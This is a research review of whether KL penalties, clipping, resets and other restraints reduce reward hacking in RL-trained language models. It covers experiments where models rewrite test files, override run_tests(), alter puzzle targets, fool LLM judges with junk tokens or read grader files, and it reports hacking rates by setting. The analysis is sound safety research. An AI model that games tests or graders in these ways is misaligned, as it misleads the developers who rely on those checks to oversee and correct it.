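The response that starts out more likely increasingly dominates the accepted responses until the policy passes nearly every time. Take the example in which the model first solves the problem 10 per cent of the time and hacks it 1 per cent of the time, with one possible response of each kind. Hacks fall from 9.1 per cent of accepted responses to 0.4 per cent by the time the policy passes 99 per cent of the time. On a hard problem that the model first solves once in 10,000 attempts and hacks once in 1,000, the correct answer falls instead, from 9.1 to 0.04 per cent of accepted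 responses.

This can work against correct answers even when they are more common overall. A model might write correct solutions in thousands of different wordings, each very unlikely, but use the same short wording whenever it hacks. The hack would then be the likeliest single response, and its probability would grow relative to all the others. Real networks share parameters between similar wordings, which should weaken this effect. Li and colleagues also note that with Adam, the usual optimiser, a hack that starts behind the correct answer can overtake it.

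Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whole strategies. In their simplified model of reasoning, a policy trained without a KL term collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In their experiments on 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, 11 of 16 responses used a binary search, which the starting model had never used. A developer who looked for hacks by reading 16 samples from the starting model could miss one that later became the usual response.

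Shenfeld and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry and tool use, with either reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from another source. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning runs had moved less from the starting model and kept more of its abilities. On the chemistry task, a method that only reinforced the model's own correct samples also stayed close to the starting model, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers did not. This suggests that the models stayed close because they trained on their own samples.

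Reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does, but this is a weak guarantee because supervised fine-tuning moves models a long way. Reinforcement learning also didn't find the best solution in a small image-classification task, where training on labels chosen to minimise divergence preserved more old knowledge. Even the closest policy that always passes is a bad one if the starting model hacks a problem more often than it solves it.

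### Learning rates, steps and clipping

A small learning rate limits how far each update can move the weights. *DAPO* used a learning rate of one millionth, and Adam changes each weight by roughly that amount or less per update. Shenfeld and colleagues used rates 10 to 50 times larger. They also found that bfloat16, a low-precision number format, rounds away many of the smallest weight changes. Training in higher precision avoided this rounding and left performance the same, so the rounding probably does little to restrain behaviour.

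Training only a few weights doesn't restrict behaviour much either. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on sets of weights to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. The add-ons matched those models' maths accuracy, though they had at most 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the original model.

Stopping early can help more, because divergence without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' RLHF experiments. At that rate, stopping halfway leaves a quarter of the divergence. *AGPO* (2026), which describes a variant of GRPO, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored slightly better with the penalty coefficient β set to zero than to 0.001, at 77.2 against 76.3 per cent on the MATH test and 30.1 against 28.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME. But without the penalty, performance declined noticeably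 when training continued for hundreds of gradient steps. A developer can catch such a decline with a test that has reliable answers, but the training reward may not show it if the policy is exploiting the verifier.

The clipping limit resets with each batch of samples. *DAPO* makes 16 gradient updates per batch, and a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.28 times as likely as it was under the policy that generated the batch. After 20 batches, the token can be $1.28^{20}$, or about 139, times as likely as it was at the start, which would raise its probability from 0.5 to 70 per cent.

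| Upper limit per batch | Growth allowed over 20 batches | Batches needed to go from one in a million to one in two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (a common default) | 38 times | 72 |
| 1.28 (*DAPO*) | 139 times | 54 |
| 11 (first stage of DeepSeek-R1) | no practical limit | 6 |

Clipping slows the rise of rare tokens the most. If a token's new probability can be at most 1.2 times its old one, a token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent in one batch, while a token at 90 per cent can never reach the limit because it would have to exceed 100 per cent. This should slow the spread of rare hacks, but it also slows rare good ideas, which is why DAPO raised the limit.

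The limit also applies to each token separately, so a hack that depends on ten unlikely tokens could become nearly 12 times as likely in one batch while every token stays within the 1.28 limit. A token can also exceed that limit, because an update meant for other tokens can push a clipped token further. If a developer makes only one update per batch, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero, clipping has no effect, because the policy being updated is still identical to the one that generated the samples.

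A KL penalty towards the policy that generated the batch, like the one in *Target Policy Optimization*, has the same weakness as clipping. The reference changes with each batch, so the total distance from the starting model can keep growing.

### How far have these models moved?

Published measurements of total divergence after RLVR are scarce. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report some in *Retaining by Doing* for two small models trained with GRPO at a β of 0.05. They also fine-tuned the same models on the starting model's own correct answers, and on correct answers from a much larger Llama model. The table gives the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, estimated from 100 test examples. Judging by the larger values, these are probably totals per response.

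| Starting model | Task | GRPO | Own correct answers | Larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | following instructions | 2.6 | 52.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | general knowledge | 4.1 | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 70.6 | 796.7 | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | following instructions | 1.5 | 25.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | general knowledge | 0.4 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 34.9 | 896.1 | 846.6 |

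GRPO moved the models much less than either kind of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of samples from the starting model still moved the models a long way (middle column), so the samples have to come from the current policy to keep the change small.

Stiennon and colleagues measured divergence in the opposite direction, so these figures can't be compared with the 14 to 18 nats of their summarisation models. A model that learns to solve Countdown puzzles stops producing its old failed attempts, which raises the forward KL even if it learns nothing strange.

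Chen and colleagues also trained models without the KL penalty (β = 0). Except for Llama trained to follow instructions, the balance between gains on the new task and losses on others was about the same as with the penalty. Chen and colleagues report divergences only for the runs with a penalty, while Shenfeld and colleagues ran their language-model experiments only without one. No one seems to have published the total divergence of two long-reasoning runs that differ only in whether they had a KL penalty, so we don't know how much further such models move when developers drop it.

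Divergence is also only a rough guide to how much a model has forgotten. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which means divergence accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation. For example, Qwen lost 0.9 percentage points on other tasks after GRPO training on Countdown, at a divergence of 34.9, but 14 points after fine-tuning on its own general-knowledge answers, at a divergence of 3.0.

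Reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's token choices. Akgül and colleagues had starting models solve maths problems and checked, at each position, whether the trained version preferred a different next token. It did at 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and the token it preferred there was nearly always among the starting model's top five candidates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 1.0 per cent for a model trained with GRPO and 4.0 per cent for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained without the penalty. The two models also differed in algorithm and training data, so the missing penalty may not explain the gap.

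Akgül and colleagues also replaced the starting model's token with the trained model's choice wherever the two differed, and recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result was guaranteed because both models always picked their top token, so the replacements reproduced the trained model's output.

Changing the choice at a small share of tokens can still produce a large total divergence. In a 10,000-token response, 2 per cent is 200 positions. If the policy raises the probability of one of two options from 40 to 90 per cent at each of them, each position adds 0.55 nats, for a total of 110 nats, or 0.011 per token.

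*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by DAPO and by GRPO. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and can't exceed 0.69 nats at any token. This limit stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the averages, but those tokens may be the ones that matter for reward hacking. In the earlier example, the policy now makes a particular choice half the time. If the reference model made that choice one time in a trillion instead of one time in a million, the ordinary KL divergence would more than double, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would stay at 0.22.

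### One wrong answer on many prompts

All of these restraints limit how a policy moves, but we can't infer much from them about whether it moves towards hacks. Li and colleagues studied this question in a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters that multiplies two digits from 2 to 9. Because there are only 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, they could compute the exact probability of every answer to every prompt throughout training.

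Their verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong answer for each prompt, so its error rate is constant. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from each prompt having its own to all 64 having the same one. They first trained the model on example answers that included a few of the accepted wrong ones, after which its accuracy was 44 per cent and its hack fraction was 0.128. They then trained it for 400 steps without a KL penalty, using the verifier's verdicts as the reward, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

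| Prompts accepting each wrong answer | Final hack fraction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 ± 0.005 | 97.4% |
| 64 | 0.160 ± 0.050 | 84.0% |

Training removed most of the hacks when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt. When one wrong answer worked on every prompt, the average hack fraction ended slightly above its starting value. The difference between the two conditions is clear, but the rise in the second is within the margin of error. One seed in that condition reached 0.56, and the other nine averaged 0.11.

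The cause is that all the prompts share the same weights. An update that makes the answer 37 more likely on one prompt tends to make it more likely on the others too. With a pass rate of $V$, an accepted answer has an advantage of $1-V$ and a rejected one has an advantage of $-V$. Let $M_{\text{accept}}$ be the total probability that the model gives to 37 on prompts that accept it, and $M_{\text{reject}}$ the total on prompts that reject it. If all prompts influence each other equally, then

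$$\text{push towards 37} \;\propto\; (1-V)\,M_{\text{accept}} - V\,M_{\text{reject}}.$$

Suppose the model passes 80 per cent of the time and is equally likely to answer 37 on each of 64 prompts. If 37 passes on 16 of them, the total weight pushing its probability up is 16 × 0.2 = 3.2, and the weight pushing it down is 48 × 0.8 = 38.4. If it passes on 60, the weights are 12 up and 3.2 down. An answer becomes more likely only if the share of its probability on prompts where it passes is higher than the model's pass rate. This becomes harder as the pass rate rises, so a hack can spread early in training and shrink later, unless it passes on every prompt, in which case training never pushes it down.

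To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the model, so that updates on one prompt couldn't affect another. The number of prompts sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference. When the same answer was accepted on every prompt, the copies' hack fraction fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 96 per cent.

In another test, the researchers used the same starting model for every verifier, one that was about equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every prompt. This time, training suppressed that answer even when the verifier accepted it on half the prompts, because the model gave it about as often on the half where the verifier rejected it. In the main experiment, the starting model gave each wrong answer mostly on prompts where the verifier accepted it, so training discouraged it less. The danger therefore depends on whether the model's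 existing mistakes coincide with the verifier's.

The learning rate greatly affected the results. The main figures use the smallest rate that brought the verifier's reward to within 0.001 of the best. The next table shows how much the hack fraction changed at each rate.

| Learning rate | Each wrong answer works on 1 prompt | One wrong answer works on all 64 | Final verifier reward in the second case |
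|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 | 0.319 |

The hack fraction in the second case rose from about one in six at 0.001 to nearly three in four at 0.003, while the verifier's reward didn't change. At 0.01, hacking increased even when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt. Other training methods also made the shared hack much worse than the main result suggests. With GRPO and groups of eight samples, the hack fraction rose by 0.663 when all the prompts accepted the same answer. With plain gradient descent, it reached 1 and accuracy fell to zero.

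A KL penalty didn't always help. When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, a penalty with β = 0.3 preserved hacks that training would otherwise have removed. It kept the hack fraction at its starting value, as the theory of the optimum predicts, and reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

The experiments also show that when fixing a verifier, it matters which errors are removed, not just how many. Li and colleagues trained a model against a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every prompt and another specific to each prompt. They then compared two repairs that each removed 64 errors, which an audit that only counted errors would have rated equally. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7 per cent accuracy, against 90.9 per cent for removing the prompt-specific ones. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points.

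The same distinction exists in coding tasks. A program that hardcodes the expected outputs for one problem's tests is useless on the next problem, while overwriting the function that checks solutions could work on all of them. Li and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why only some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking. They haven't tested this on a large language model.

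Li and colleagues' model is also very different from a language model. Its responses are two tokens long, and it learned its hacks from examples the researchers supplied, so it did not have to discover them. A shared hack here is the same string on every prompt, whereas a language model might overwrite tests with different code each time. The formula for the push also leaves out other effects of shared weights, which Li and colleagues found to be about as large. When they used measurements of how strongly the prompts influenced each other, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change caused by other prompts in 70 per cent of the cases they checked, compared with 53 per cent, little better than guessing, when they assumed equal influence.

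## In controlled experiments, does a stronger penalty reduce reward hacking?

A stronger KL penalty reduced reward hacking in some controlled experiments and made no difference in others. It helped most when models were exploiting a learned reward model or a language-model judge. When models could tamper with their own tests, coefficients of up to 0.01 did almost nothing, while a coefficient of 0.05 stopped both the hacking and most of the learning. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models learned to hack with or without the penalty, and that their written reasoning was less faithful with the penalty.

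### A test file the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which every hack is easy to detect. For each Countdown puzzle, the model receives two Python files and returns edited versions of both. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test that checks the answer. Instead of solving the puzzle, the model can rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. A response counts as a hack if it passes that test without solving the original puzzle.

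When the researchers trained eight models on this task with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. They then tried fine-tuning the models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the returned test, as developers commonly do. But o4-mini had sometimes edited the test when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2 per cent of the examples were hacks.

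The fine-tuned models hardly hacked at first, but during reinforcement learning the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80 and 90 per cent. Neither model had learned to hack without the examples. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout training and it solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B never started hacking, even though its examples included the hacks.

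To separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on exactly 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. Hacking started earlier when the share was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent hacking when the share was 5 per cent, and at roughly half when it was 10 or 20 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B ended near 80 per cent at all three shares.

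The examples also seem to have influenced which hack a model used. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always replaced the checking function, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while a 3B model trained by reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. Some of the hacking carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions that used a hack rose from 4 to 41 per cent.

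This seeding weakens a KL penalty because the reference model is usually the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has taught the model to hack 1.2 per cent of the time, hacking every time requires a divergence of only 4.4 nats. The initial share of hacks can also determine whether training improves correctness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated this with one-step decision problems. Correctness improved when hacks began as 10 per cent of accepted responses, improved and then declined at 30 per cent, and declined throughout at 50 per cent.

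### Above 96 per cent at every coefficient

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, varied the KL penalty on Countdown-Code. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on demonstrations from o4-mini, 10 per cent of which were hacks, and then trained it using GRPO with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The model hacked more than 96 per cent of the time at all three settings.

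A rough calculation shows why the penalty was ineffective. Suppose the fine-tuned model hacks as often as its demonstrations do, one time in ten. A policy that always hacks then has a divergence from that model of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1. The researchers didn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the two numbers are on the same scale.

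Suppose also that the model starts by solving 20 per cent of puzzles, close to the accuracy they report before reinforcement learning, and that these rates are the same for every puzzle. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives the following:

| β | Penalty for always hacking | Best policy: correct | Best policy: hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
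| 0.3 | 0.69 | 61.5% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 35.9% | 17.9% |

No penalty coefficient brings the best policy's hacking rate below 10 per cent, because the penalty only pulls the policy back towards the starting model, which already hacks at that rate.

The trained models also hacked far more than the 33 per cent in the table. At β = 0.01, the best policy beats one that always hacks by only 0.011, and a slightly higher pass rate would cancel that advantage. Replacing the checking function works on every puzzle, and a small model can do it more reliably than it can do arithmetic. As Li and colleagues found with their multiplication model, a hack that works on every prompt can spread quickly through shared weights.

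The fine-tuned model may have started with a lower hack rate than its demonstrations, since Damani and colleagues describe it as showing little hacking, but this would barely change the result. At β = 0.01, the penalty for always hacking would be 0.046 if the model initially hacked one time in a hundred, and 0.14 if it hacked one time in a million.

In a related explanation, Damani and colleagues argue that KL acts on tokens, whereas hacking is a property of a whole response, and that a hacked file can reuse much of the text the fine-tuned model would have written anyway. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about rewards for agreeing with the majority answer, which is that KL penalizes changing a few answer tokens less than changing the whole chain of reasoning. But token-level divergences add up to the divergence of the whole response, so the penalty does apply to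 the hack. It is small because the hack adds only a few nats, which are multiplied by a very small β.

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose reduced hacking to 1 per cent. They train a second model, a *discriminator*, to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses, and multiply the verifier's reward by the probability that the discriminator gives to a response being a demonstration. If a kind of response makes up a share $\rho$ of the demonstrations and $\pi$ of the policy's passing responses, an ideal discriminator gives it

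$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}.$$

When hacks make up 10 per cent of the demonstrations and 96 per cent of the policy's responses, a hack gets a reward of 0.09 and a correct answer gets 0.96. The hack loses about nine-tenths of its reward, compared with about one-fortieth under the KL penalty at β = 0.01. In the actual run, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back. Accuracy reached about 60 per cent, nearly as high as with training on the true reward.

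An ideal discriminator would reduce hacking only to 10 per cent, the rate in the demonstrations, so the discriminator doesn't fully explain the 1 per cent hacking rate. The method also needs demonstrations that are mostly honest, and the researchers don't expect it to prevent hacking in every case.

They ran the same three coefficients on story writing, with a language model judging each story against a human one. Here, larger coefficients kept the stories somewhat more like human writing, but the win rate improved less. At β = 0.001, their default for this task, more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human stories.

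### A coefficient that stopped the hacking

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on another coding task. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The grader called run_tests(), but it also accepted a version of that function written by the model. A response earned 3 points if it passed the real tests or if its own run_tests() ran without error, plus 0.5 if the code compiled.

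The researchers compared no penalty, an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, and a variant called *persona-preserving regularization*. The variant penalizes divergence only on responses that the model generates without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request), whereas the training problems came with a system prompt describing the model as an expert programmer. The table gives accuracy followed by the hacking rate, in per cent.

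| System prompt at test time | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert programmer (as in training) | 38.0 / 0 | 45.4 / 49.8 | 40.7 / 0 | 44.2 / 0.2 |
| none | 43.3 / 0 | 43.3 / 41.8 | 42.0 / 0 | 45.1 / 0 |
| helpful assistant | 37.3 / 0 | 43.3 / 54.7 | 38.9 / 0 | 42.7 / 0 |
| told not to hack | 39.3 / 0 | 44.0 / 53.6 | 39.6 / 0 | 44.9 / 0 |

The KL penalty eliminated the hacking under all four prompts. The penalized model's accuracy also stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. The loss of accuracy relative to training without a penalty is less certain than the fall in hacking, because the largest gain without a penalty was 7.4 points, and results under the prompt that produced it varied by 6.3 points.

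The penalty was too small to explain why hacking disappeared. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), the source of the environment, reports that Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of responses before training. Moving from that rate to hacking every time is a divergence of 7.0 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.35 at a coefficient of 0.05. On a problem that the model can't solve, a hack earns 3 points, or at least 2 after GRPO's usual normalisation. The best policy under this penalty would therefore still hack nearly every problem it couldn't solve.

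That is roughly what the model did without a penalty, when 85 to 98 per cent of its responses were either correct answers or hacks. The penalised model must have been a long way from its best policy when training stopped after 200 steps. In *Steering RL Training*, ordinary runs took 80 to 100 steps to start hacking regularly. A penalty that slowed all learning could have delayed the hack past step 200 instead of preventing it. Distinguishing the two would require a longer run.

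The two coding experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in the penalty coefficient, in how often the starting model hacks and in how much it has to learn. Damani and colleagues started with a model that had seen well over a thousand demonstrations of hacking. Zhao and colleagues trained a model that had to find the hack for itself, and a modest penalty may be enough to keep a rare behaviour from becoming common in a short run.

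### Putting the penalty somewhere else

The variant in the table almost eliminated hacking and kept the accuracy gains with the same coefficient as the ordinary penalty, 0.05. Even a coefficient of 0.01 kept hacking at or below 0.7 per cent under the four prompts. The main exception was a prompt that described the loophole and invited the model to use it. With that prompt, the model still hacked in 7.6 per cent of responses at a coefficient of 0.01. Larger coefficients mostly reduced accuracy.

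This is surprising because the variant does not directly penalise responses to the training prompt, which are the ones that earn the reward. Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that discouraging the hack in the model's default behaviour makes it rarer everywhere, so reinforcement learning samples and reinforces fewer hacks. Delay could also explain part of this result, but a general slowdown is less likely because the variant's accuracy rose about as much as in unpenalised training.

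*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty only to changes in the probabilities the model assigns to the prompt's tokens, not to those it writes. Hacking stayed under 3 per cent on three tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100 per cent, and accuracy was as good or better. This penalty doesn't limit how far the responses can diverge, so any protection it gives can't come from a KL budget in the usual sense. The researchers think models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task.

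Penalising the hack directly is simpler if developers can recognise it. *Steering RL Training* compared several ways of doing this, with three runs of each. Without intervention, all runs learned to hack, and the trained models did so 79 per cent of the time in evaluation. Subtracting reward from responses that a perfect monitor flagged cut the rate to about zero, and the models wrote better code than models trained without the loophole. With a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, one of the three runs still learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent.

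### Reward models, judges and rules

Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty, reference resets and a method called *gradient regularisation* across several kinds of reward. They began with Reddit summaries and, like Gao and colleagues, treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used smaller reward models as proxies. The table shows how often the large model scored the policy's summary above the one in the dataset.

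| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The Pythia runs used KL coefficients (β) from 0.03 to 0.1 with a fixed reference model, and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Because each reset loosens the total constraint, after five rounds a run with resets at β = 0.3 should in theory match a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06. With the 1-billion-parameter model, these two settings did reach similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

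Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to what happens between resets. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient is large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the proxy becomes better at ranking pairs of the policy's own responses, so the next reset starts from a policy on which the proxy is more accurate. They therefore reset every 200 steps and keep training after the reward has stalled.

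Gradient regularisation tries to get the same benefit without a reference model. The idea is that many hacks are narrow peaks in the reward: one odd format fools the reward model, but a slightly different response doesn't. Near such a peak, small changes to the weights alter the reward sharply. The method therefore adds a charge for the squared size of the gradient, which it estimates in three steps:

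1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights $\phi$, giving $g_1 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi)$.
2. Shift the weights slightly along that gradient and compute it again, giving $g_2 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi + \varepsilon g_1)$.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1).$$

For a small $\varepsilon$, the difference $(g_2 - g_1)/\varepsilon$ is approximately the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g_1\rVert^2$. The update therefore lowers both the loss and the size of the gradient, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. It does not limit the distance from the starting model.

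They tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences and the final judgments. They also tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where either a rule or Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct checked the answers. AlpacaFarm results are percentage win rates against reference answers, and GSM8K results are true accuracy in per cent.

| Task and reward | Model | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
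|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Same | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Same | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| Same | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| Same | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |

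With a learned reward model, the KL penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over no penalty. The researchers tuned β for each model over values from 0.03 to 0.15. They also stopped every run early based on its win rate, so the penalty's benefit was in addition to that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a penalty did little more than early stopping does.

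The penalty helped most when a language model acted as the judge. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. With a β of 0.05, it rose to 55.5 per cent. The smaller model gained only 3.5 points, about as much as results varied between runs. In the smaller model's unpenalised runs, responses filled up with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to score them too highly.

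A KL penalty works much better against hacks of this kind than against an edited test file. The correctness reward was at most 2, so at β = 0.05 the penalty outweighs it once a hack requires more than 40 nats of divergence. A string of brackets and meaningless tags could exceed that within a few dozen tokens if each token is unlikely under the reference model, while a competent edit to a test file may require only a few nats. Still, a penalty doesn't always prevent a judge from being hacked, as the Llama-3.1-8B runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* showed.

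With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. This kind of reward leaves little hacking for a penalty to prevent. Part of the reward was for format, though, and Ackermann and colleagues consider it mild hacking when an unpenalised model focuses on format at the expense of correct answers. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 did not improve that balance. They chose this value from their earlier experiments and didn't tune it for maths, so a smaller β might have reduced accuracy less.

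Resets were less consistent on AlpacaFarm than on summaries. For the two larger models, they did slightly worse than a fixed reference. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, resets had the highest win rate of the three methods in the run with the most accurate reward model, and the lowest in the other two. The researchers didn't test resets on GSM8K, so we can't tell from their results whether resets reduce hacking when the reward comes from a verifier, as it did when DeepSeek and Ant Group used them.

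Gradient regularisation had the best score in every row, but it may not work for coding hacks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a wrong answer if the reward is flat around that answer. A loophole that accepts any override of the test function might create such a flat region, since hundreds of differently written overrides would all earn full reward.

Some evidence also comes from image generation. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) finds that an adaptive KL penalty reduced one visible hack, producing white backgrounds, while rewards stayed high. It also lists scores for an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, trained to raise a measure called PickScore. Removing the penalty raised PickScore from 23.31 to 23.41 but lowered ImageReward, a separate measure of human preference, from 1.28 to 1.24. These differences are small, and a third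 measure, of visual appeal, improved without the penalty.

### What these designs cannot show

The coding and maths experiments that included a KL comparison used models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models might solve more problems legitimately and so have less to gain from hacking, or they might find subtler hacks that the researchers' checks would miss.

The coding experiments also use planted flaws that are unusually easy to exploit. The same override earns full reward on every problem, and the prompt either includes the test file or names the function to replace. Many real flaws work only on certain tasks, so hacks that exploit them should spread less easily. The planted flaws also stay in place for the whole run, whereas developers fix real ones when they notice them.

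Few values of β have been tested. Damani and colleagues went no higher than 0.01, while Zhao and colleagues tested the ordinary penalty only at 0.05, on a different task with a different model. Nobody has tested one coding task across the full range, from coefficients too weak to matter to ones that prevent learning, so we don't know whether some value in between stops the hacking and keeps the gains. Both papers report hacking rates by coefficient rather than by final divergence, so their results are hard to apply to recipes with other reward scales or response lengths.

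Most comparisons rest on three runs or fewer. The largest benefit of a KL penalty, the rise from 1.9 to 55.5 per cent with a language-model judge, comes from one run per condition. Whether the hack emerges in a short run may also be a matter of chance.

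## Does reward hacking in released models follow their developers' KL choices?

Too few released models have both a known KL setting and a published hacking rate to show whether reward hacking follows developers' KL choices. One that has both is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with a KL penalty but hacked more often than the 12 other models in the same test. No benchmark with usable figures includes a model whose developer is known to have dropped the penalty. Hacking rates also vary so much with the task and the prompt that differences between models tested on different benchmarks are mostly due to the benchmarks.

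### What DeepSeek changed when its reward model failed

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model that DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to make R1 more helpful. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses randomised. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't favour answers just for being long.

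The policy exploited the reward model anyway. Its reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek interprets the fall as reward hacking, though some of it could be ordinary forgetting, because a reward for helpfulness does little to maintain programming skill.

DeepSeek therefore limited preference rewards to the end of R1's training and kept learned reward models out of reasoning tasks. It cites the risk of hacking, the computation needed to retrain such models, and the complexity this would add. These decisions concern the reward, not the KL penalty, which was probably already in place when the hacking appeared.

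### Hacking rates beside KL settings

Four benchmarks from 2026 give usable figures for models with public weights:

- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave models a command line and multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs. Hacks included reading the grader's own files and inventing intermediate results.
- Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked agents to build predictive models from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data.
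- Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a mock file system to text games. It held temptations such as the solution, a bug in the game's code or the opponent's instructions.
- Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the reference solution and the tests in a folder beside each of 89 programming and system tasks, and logged whether the agent opened them.

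| Model | KL setting | Benchmark | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | β = 0.001, reference reset every 400 steps | Thaman | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not established | same | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | specialists close to earlier settings, no figure; then distillation | Prasad and colleagues | 55.3% |
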